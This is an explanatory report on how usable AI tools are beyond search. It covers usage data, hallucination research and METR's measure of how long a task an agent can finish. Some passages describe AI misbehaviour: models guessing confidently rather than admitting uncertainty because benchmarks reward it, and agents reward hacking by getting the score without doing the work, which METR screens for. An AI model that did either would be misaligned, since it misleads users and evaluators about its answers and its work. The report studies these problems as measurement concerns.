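# How long until AI is usable for more than search help, and how to judge the progress

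## What AI tools are and what "usable" can mean

General-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take requests in ordinary language and produce text, computer code or images. Increasingly, they also carry out actions on a computer. They became widely known as chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and many people still use them as a better search engine, asking a question, reading the explanation and then doing the work themselves. Developers now offer the same tools for doing the work. Whether the tools are good enough for that, and if not, when they will be, depends on how they operate and what a person intends to do with the result.

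### From predicting words to taking actions

Each tool is built around a large language model ("model" for short), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text. It works by predicting what comes next. Jiang's *Introduction to Large Language Models* (2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, illustrates this with the opening "The cat sat on the". The model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, say 0.41 for "mat", 0.19 for "floor" and 0.11 for "sofa". The tool picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

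A model that predicts the next word can also answer questions. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*. The most probable continuation is her name, so a correct prediction is also a correct answer. The model learns such facts in training, when a program has it predict each next word of a real text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the actual word more probable.

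A model with only this training continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the methods. In one, people give feedback on answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. In the other, which suits mathematics and code, the training rewards correct answers. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which helps most on problems where someone can check each step.

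The program does not look up facts at any point in this process. Training rewards text that sounds right, as Jiang puts it, so a model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. In Jiang's example, someone asks for a script to run a job on Aurora, an Argonne supercomputer, and the model confidently writes commands for scheduling software that Aurora does not use.

Connecting the model to a search engine helps with this. Software first fetches relevant documents and adds them to the text the model predicts from, without changing the model's parameters. Answers become more current, and the user gets sources to open. But the model still predicts its answer, so it can misread an accurate page or repeat the errors in an inaccurate one. Argonne's assistant searches user guides and live data on the lab's machines, and users are still told to confirm anything critical.

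An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, files or a code runner, and software that runs it in a loop. The model produces a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model produces the next command. This continues for minutes or hours, until the task is finished or something goes wrong. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts a model, which can describe investment strategies, with an agent, which can place the trades. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions and finds that OpenAI's stresses finishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own steps and use of tools. On either definition, a mistake becomes the starting point for the agent's next step, rather than only appearing on a screen where someone may notice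 it. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which a pop-up advertisement derailed an agent's entire task.

### One report at four levels of use

Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles is thinking of selling them in Portugal. A manager needs a market report on how many people buy them there, who sells them, at what prices, under what rules, and whether the company should go ahead. She can use AI for the report at four levels.

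The lightest use is lookup, where AI finds or explains something and she does the rest. She asks who the main sellers are, or what a safety certificate covers, and gets an answer with links. The system has to be right most of the time, and its sources have to be easy to open, because she will want to check any figure that matters. A wrong answer then wastes a few minutes of her time.

In drafting, AI turns a writer's notes and articles into a first version, which she reworks. The draft can contain mistakes and still be usable, as long as fixing it takes less time than starting from nothing. She also has to know the subject well enough to spot the mistakes, since a fluent paragraph about an invented competitor reads much like one about a real competitor.

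Supervised delegation means handing over the whole job and checking the result. An agent searches the trade statistics, collects prices from shop websites, builds the spreadsheet and writes the report. The system has to complete every stage while keeping to the goal, and it has to leave sources and calculations that the manager can check in much less time than the work would have taken. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, also uses report writing as its example. It counts work as accepted when it meets the agreed requirements and is correct, complete and fit for purpose. The resources it counts as spent include the effort of specifying the task, supervising it, correcting the result and fitting that result into other work. A report can be accurate throughout and still fail the manager because it doesn't address whether the company should enter the market.

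In unattended delegation, nobody checks the agent's work. The agent updates the report every month, and the company's ordering software uses the figures to set stock levels for Portugal. Average quality matters less at this level than the worst month of the year, and severe errors have to be rare enough for the company to absorb. When a shop redesigns its website and the prices come out as nonsense, the system has to stop and call for a person.

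Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the car industry's levels of self-driving. The most similar published scale is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which follows one request, for an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States, through five levels. At the lowest, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. By the middle level, the agent plans the work, does the reading and comes back for the user's comments. At the highest, the user can only watch. That scale is based on the user's role during the work, whereas the four levels of use are based on what happens to the result, which is probably closer to what someone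 asking about usability wants to know.

Feng and colleagues argue that how much an agent does alone is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a simple one whose only tool is a calculator run in the background all day. A forecast therefore can't give a single date when models become capable enough for unattended use. Such use is already reasonable for some small, well-bounded jobs and may stay unreasonable for others long after models can do them.

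### What to fix before asking for a date

The question "How long until AI is usable?" can be answered only once the person asking specifies the field, the level of use, the required success rate and the consequences of a mistake.

How usable an AI tool is depends on the field, largely because some work is easier to check. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), an article on scientific work, reports that efficiency gains are greatest where people can state the expected behaviour in advance and test for it automatically. Much of programming fits that description, but a market report mostly doesn't, since no program can test whether "wait a year" was good advice. Performance can also vary within a field. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia, so a tool that does well on a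 report about consumers in Chicago may do badly on one about consumers in Addis Ababa.

Whether an AI system is usable depends on what it is used for. A system that finds Portuguese sales figures well enough for a manager to read may be nowhere near good enough to order stock based on them.

A 95% success rate may be plenty for a single report, but the risk of a failure grows with each additional report. If an unattended system produces a good report 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of twelve good monthly reports in a row is 0.95^12, or about 54%. The company should therefore expect at least one bad report in nearly half of all years.

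Whether that is tolerable depends on what a bad month costs. At a failure rate of one in twenty, a mistake that wastes €200 of staff time costs an average of €10 a report, which the company will hardly notice. A mistake that sends €400,000 worth of bicycles to a country with no demand for them costs an average of €20,000 a report if the company can't recover the money. This is why Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that people still had to verify what AI systems produce in medicine and finance.

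Once all four are fixed, evidence can settle the question. For example, when will an agent write market reports on consumer goods that a manager can approve after half an hour of checking, nineteen times out of twenty, if a bad report wastes a week at most? The date may be very different if nobody checks the reports.

### Why people still ask

More than a billion people use AI, but how usable it is remains unsettled, partly because its abilities are so uneven. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported. In April of the same year, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that the best models it tested spoiled about a quarter of a document's content over twenty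 successive edits. Newer models still struggle with routine files. On a test of professional spreadsheet work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the leading score is 38.3%, by a version of Gemini 4.

The two kinds of result are less contradictory than they look. An AI tool can make many failed attempts at a proof, because only one has to succeed and a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step, can reject the rest. When the tool edits an accountant's ledger, every edit has to be right, and there is usually no such program to catch mistakes, so a small deletion on the ninth edit is still there on the twentieth.

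People also use AI for different things and judge it by their own use. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search", and called the gap between common use and what AI can do "immense". OpenAI sells the product, so it is not a neutral source, but its usage figures do show that some people use AI for longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that, by May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users of its agent Codex had made at least one request that a model, working from transcripts, estimated would take a person more than an hour. The figure includes requests that Codex may not have completed successfully. Someone who gives AI an afternoon's programming and someone who caught a chatbot inventing a reference will therefore give honest but conflicting reports of how usable AI is.

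### Benchmarks, success rates and field records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. It becomes less useful as systems approach the highest achievable score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. Scores then clustered just below a ceiling of about 93%, which exists because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and the test could no longer separate good systems from better ones. Lee's larger worry is that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks at work depend on other tasks, their goals change partway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good.

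A success rate is the share of attempts that meet the scoring rule, and every claim that AI "can do" a task depends on one. Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems of late 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems manage far longer tasks, but the length still depends on the success rate required. An 80% success rate also doesn't show whether the failures are predictable. One system might always solve the same eighty tasks out of a hundred and never the other twenty, while another might solve any given task four times out of five. A manager could learn which tasks the first system fails and work around them, but she would have to check everything the second system produced.

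A field record is data on how AI performed on tasks that people gave it in their ordinary work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an automated classifier judged whether tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents succeeded, and whether a person had stepped in. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had corrected the agent or given it a new instruction at least once. A benchmark that runs without human help cannot measure how often people step in. Field records are biased because people tend to give AI tasks they expect it to complete. In this case, OpenAI was also grading its own product and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

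### The order of the judgement

This report starts with what people use AI for today and how far they can trust its answers. It then covers how long a task AI can finish, how well it does whole paid jobs, whether it succeeds every time or only often, and whether handing work over still saves time after counting the time spent checking. It compares test scores with records of real-world use, and both with the gains measured in trials, company results and economic statistics. It also reviews past forecasts to judge how much confidence a new one deserves. Estimating dates for each field is worthwhile only after these steps, as is choosing the indicators that would show whether to revise those dates.

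## Finding the starting point: what people use AI for and how far its answers can be trusted

To estimate when AI will be usable for more than search, it helps to know how much people already use it for other tasks. Nobody has a record of all AI use. The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use models to sort large samples of their own customers' conversations. Each company's figures therefore describe only its own products and the people who chose them.

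### What people ask ChatGPT for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A model sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. Nobody on the research team read these messages. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's labels with people's labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

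The study sorts ChatGPT messages by three purposes. "Asking" means wanting information or advice, such as last year's inflation rate or what to look for in a health plan. "Doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something, such as a rewritten email or a piece of code. "Expressing" covers messages whose sender wants neither. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Among messages that seemed to be part of a job, 56% were doing and 35% were asking.

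Asking corresponds fairly well to lookup. Doing is harder to place because it includes both drafting and supervised delegation, and the model that sorts the messages has no data on what the user did with the result. Most of the doing at work was probably drafting. Writing was the largest work topic, at about 40% of work messages, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. Someone who pastes in her own email can quickly tell whether the new version still says what she meant.

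Use moved towards lookup during the study. Asking and doing were equally common in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had reached 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%.

OpenAI publishes a monthly series called Signals, which sorts a million messages a month from consumer accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the October 2026 release that the largest topic in September was practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and health questions) at 28.1%, followed by writing at 21.4%. Seeking information (including facts, products and recipes) made up 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. Guidance and information together make up 48.3%, so close to half of consumer messages are still about finding something out. This is a rough figure because some guidance requests ask for a finished product, such as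 a printable training plan.

In the same series, work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, and help with programming, mathematics and data fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. The total was growing fast, so these falling shares don't mean that people do less work with ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues counted 716 million work messages a day in June 2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier, even though the work share had dropped from 47% to 27%.

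That 27% and the newer 32.2% come from different series, so they don't show that work use has recovered. The two series differ even for months that both cover. Search Engine Journal points out that for mid-2025, information seeking was 24% of messages in the study but 18.3% in Signals, although both used the same sorting instructions. OpenAI has not explained the difference. Trends within one series are more trustworthy than comparisons between the two.

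OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes ChatGPT as moving "beyond answers and into action". The main figure behind this compares use at work with use elsewhere, rather than use over time. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it, where asking is still the largest category. The split looks similar in poorer countries. A separate paper, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), sorted conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by the three purposes. Asking was the most common in all four countries, and work conversations leaned towards doing.

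All of OpenAI's consumer figures leave out company accounts, and Signals also leaves out Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical use. This matters because the missing users are the ones most likely to hand over whole tasks. Chatterji and colleagues suspected that technical help was shrinking partly because programmers were moving to other tools.

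### Where people hand over work

In June 2026, OpenAI's economists looked at those other tools in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). They counted how many active users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and how much of the text the two tools produced came from Codex.

| Type of user | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of text produced |
|---|---|---|
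| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

How common it is to hand work over to AI therefore depends on whether one counts people or text. Counting text exaggerates it, because an agent can write thousands of words of code and commands for one request, while a question about opening hours takes a sentence to answer. But the few people who use agents give them a lot to do, so counting people understates it.

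OpenAI reports that 70.2% of individual Codex users asked for more than an hour's worth of work in May 2026. Because so few people use Codex, that is at most about seven in every thousand individual users of OpenAI's tools. But the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of skilled work rose quickly, from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May.

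Adoption is uneven inside companies too. Johnston and colleagues found that, on company accounts, the average engineer got 26.8% of their AI-produced text from Codex, while the average legal user got 1.9%. At OpenAI, lawyers and recruiters went from almost no Codex use in January 2026 to heavy use by the end of April. Staff there have unlimited access, training sessions and colleagues who build the product, so other legal departments are unlikely to adopt it that fast.

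In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what the user got from them. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations in its chat app and its office agent, Cowork. Documents and reports made up 15% and guidance 11%. In work conversations, documents were the most common output, at 20%, and explanations made up 9%. In personal conversations, explanations and recommendations together made up nearly half.

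Blog posts show the difference between drafting with AI and delegating to it. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median session that produced one contained a single instruction from the user. This is partly because Claude Code more often runs on Anthropic's stronger models, but even on the same model, Claude Code sessions left more decisions to Claude. People seem to delegate partly because the product encourages it, which fits Feng and colleagues' point that autonomy is a design choice.

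Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers use AI differently. Coding was the top use of Claude's chat app in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, while Chatterji and colleagues found programming in only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The Decoder's article also reports that long-standing Claude users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newcomers to simply give an instruction, and more likely to refine the work over several rounds, which is evidence against the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience. Their conversations also succeeded about four percentage points more often on comparable tasks.

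Population surveys can count people who use no AI or several tools, which company logs can't, but they rely on people's memories. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, asked people in six countries, including Japan, Argentina and the United States, what they had used AI for in the past week. In mid-2025, 24% had used it to get information, up from 11% a year before, and 21% had used it to create something such as text, images or code. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users is more recent but doesn't represent the public, since about 30% of its respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

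### How often lookup goes wrong

Much of what people use AI for is lookup, and the largest international test of news answers suggests that AI had not mastered it in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

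They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged roughly 35%.

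The study is better evidence of how lookup fails than of how often it fails in December 2026. The 45% can include true answers that failed because a link led to the wrong article, and news is a hard subject for a program whose training ended months earlier. The journalists collected the answers from free versions in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models several times. Even before those replacements, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results had fallen from 51% in its first round of testing to 37% in this one.

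Bad sourcing is especially harmful in lookup, because users catch wrong answers by opening the source. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a study for Columbia University's Tow Center, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested how well eight AI search tools identify sources. They took ten articles from each of twenty publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The AI tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers.

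Few people use AI to trace an excerpt, so these rates don't apply to questions such as how to descale a kettle. The lack of warning is the more general problem, because it means users have to check every answer, and for this task Google would have been quicker.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, three of them at OpenAI, offers the most influential explanation of hallucination. It argues that models guess because training leaves gaps in their knowledge and most tests reward guessing.

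The gaps come from learning to predict text. A model with enough examples rarely gets things that follow patterns wrong, such as spelling, but arbitrary facts are harder. Nothing about a person's name makes 3 March a likelier birthday than 9 October, so a model can only give the date reliably if it appeared often enough in the training text. The paper derives a lower limit for this kind of error. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only this training should be wrong about at least roughly a fifth of birthdays. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

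Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and nearly all of the ten widely used ones that the researchers examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". On those benchmarks, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model can reliably answer 60 of them and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

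| What the model does when unsure | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Admits it | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model scores ten points higher, although nearly a third of its answers are false. Taking a point off for each wrong answer reverses the order. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess adds *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. That is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points only above 90%.

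Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly. They want this in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would do little if the others kept rewarding guesses.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper included an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks first by correct answers, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

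The theory explains invented birthdays better than it explains the broadcasters' findings, because gaps in what a model learned in training don't cause it to misread an article that a search has already fetched, or to attach the wrong link to it. Declining to answer also has a drawback, since people will go back to a search engine if a lookup tool refuses half of all questions. How well a model's confidence predicts whether it is right is part of its reliability, and matters even more when the model is acting than when it is answering questions.

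### What has reduced the problem

Developers have reduced hallucination by training models to decline to answer some questions, having them reason before answering, and letting them search. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested the model with web access on questions typical of ChatGPT use. The share of factual claims with an error was 65% lower for the version that reasons before answering than for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. OpenAI was grading its own product, but it is hard to attribute such a large drop to generous grading alone.

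Some tests have also started taking off points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, introduced in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead by getting 53% right, more than any other model at the time. Yet on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. A model can answer many more questions correctly without getting any better at declining the ones it would get wrong. A user who hears that a new model "knows more" should therefore expect fewer wrong answers overall, but not necessarily more warning of the ones that remain.

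### The levels already common in each field

Lookup is by far the most common level of AI use for everyday questions, health advice and study. The error rates from 2025 were low enough for recipes and first explanations, but too high for anyone to repeat a news answer without opening its source. Newer models are better, but users still have to open the source.

Drafting with AI is routine in office work. Writing is the most common work use of ChatGPT, and producing documents is the most common on Claude, usually with the user revising over many rounds. People are also using ChatGPT for increasingly varied tasks at work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities, and across the 74 countries with complete data, the share of messages in the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, Search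 Engine Journal reported. Delegating a whole report to AI is still unusual outside companies that have adopted agents.

Supervised delegation has become ordinary in software. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Using freelance job postings for comparison, it estimated that the value of the typical task rose about 25% over those seven months. The share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. But among engineers on OpenAI's company accounts, heavy users of Codex pull up the total. All the engineers together got 88.3% of their AI-produced text from Codex, while the average engineer got 26.8%.

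Scientists delegate to AI the parts of their work that most resemble programming. In an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions, data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

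Unattended delegation is the hardest level to identify in these records. Johnston and colleagues found OpenAI employees who run several agents at once for a combined 71 hours a day, far more than one person could watch step by step. But a log of requests and running times doesn't show whether someone read the result before using it.

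## Measuring how long a task AI can finish

People now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours, but records of those requests don't show how long a job an agent can actually finish. The best-known measurement of that comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

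METR's chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR uses human time because scores on different benchmarks can't be compared, while human time puts a five-second job and an eight-hour job on the same scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years later, could write complex programs. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

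### How METR gets from tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained and clearly specified, with a result that a program can score. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 single steps from a software developer's day, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. A third set, HCAST, covers much of the range between them. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one of the eight-hour tasks, which is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip.

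A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task if each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took to complete the task while checking it for faults.

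Next, the agent attempts every task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Software and staff check the results for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work, and reviewers correct any affected scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which here falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

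*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The fitted values of *h* and *k* are the ones that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* / 4^(1/*k*).

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, for example, in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which makes *k* about 0.58. With those values, the formula predicts success on about 71% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 43% at eight-hour tasks. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a horizon of almost five hours still fails more than a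 quarter of the time on one-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

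### The readings from 2025 and 2026

Most of the measurements below come from METR. The figure for o3 appears in the conference version of the method paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in Lee's article on measuring AI performance.

| First reported by METR | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
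| April 2025 | o3 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours |
| November 2026 | Leading public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

METR changed its set of tasks twice in this period and corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so small differences between the rows mean little.

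Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have increased in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. It put the doubling time at 196 days (about 6.4 months) over the whole period, but about 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

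These estimates imply very different yearly growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, one that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. The choice of tasks also has a large effect. For models released since 2024, the January revision alone shortened the doubling time from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold, although no model had changed. It is much safer to say that progress on these tasks has been very fast than to rely on any particular rate.

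By early 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. This left few tasks near the 50% point, making it hard to estimate. Lee reported that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and that David Rein, a METR researcher, called it "extremely noisy". The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, equivalent to more than a year of progress at the 2026 rate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

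The November report raised that ceiling by adding tasks that take people much longer. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the leading public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On the coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings, or one every four months over the 20 months since March 2025. That is close to the trend Kinniment and colleagues report, even though the tasks are different.

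Horizons at 80% are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. The true figure may be somewhat higher. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that METR's 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% rise. Four hours is almost nine times the 27 minutes that METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier, though partly on different tasks. In the spring of 2026, someone who wanted four good results out of five could hand over about half a day's work if it resembled METR's tasks, rather than the two days suggested by the 50% horizon.

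### What a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean

According to METR's FAQ, a horizon of 27 hours describes how hard a task is, measured by how long a person would need to do it. It is commonly misread as how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that has been running all night may be stuck, so a long run doesn't show that it has a long horizon.

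The human times also come from people who are new to each task, so METR compares its testers to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who has worked on the project for years. An insider would probably take less time. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, the person who built a system might finish a 27-hour task on it in under three hours. A team deciding what to hand over to AI should therefore estimate how long the job would take a capable newcomer, who would probably need longer than the team would.

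The horizon also depends on the field. When METR measured horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, it would be about 16 minutes when the software horizon is 27 hours.

METR also says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, even though a working day is about eight hours. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing work that a program can't score. Even for the market report on electric bicycles, someone may have to persuade a dealer in Lisbon to share his prices.

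### Disputes over the tasks, the testers and the scale

Critics complained about the shortage of long tasks well before METR's own warning. The researcher Shashwat Goel noted that only 14 tasks in the test took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for ranking the leading models of 2025. With so few, a model that learns to do two or three more of them can gain a lot on the chart. The Decoder cited his analysis when reporting on Claude Opus 4.5, but wrote that the test covered only 14 samples, when the whole test was much larger. METR has since added tasks twice. The test now has more than 200, but they fall into about 80 families of similar problems, so they provide less independent evidence than the total suggests.

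Goel also objected that the topics of METR's tasks are public. A company could train a model on the same kinds of problem, such as cybersecurity puzzles, and get a higher reading without making the model better at much else. METR keeps many of the tasks themselves private, and when it tests open models it uses only hosting companies that retain no data. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but a company could still train on similar problems.

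The human times have also drawn criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That is some evidence that they were competent, but it doesn't address the complaint that they were few and unrepresentative.

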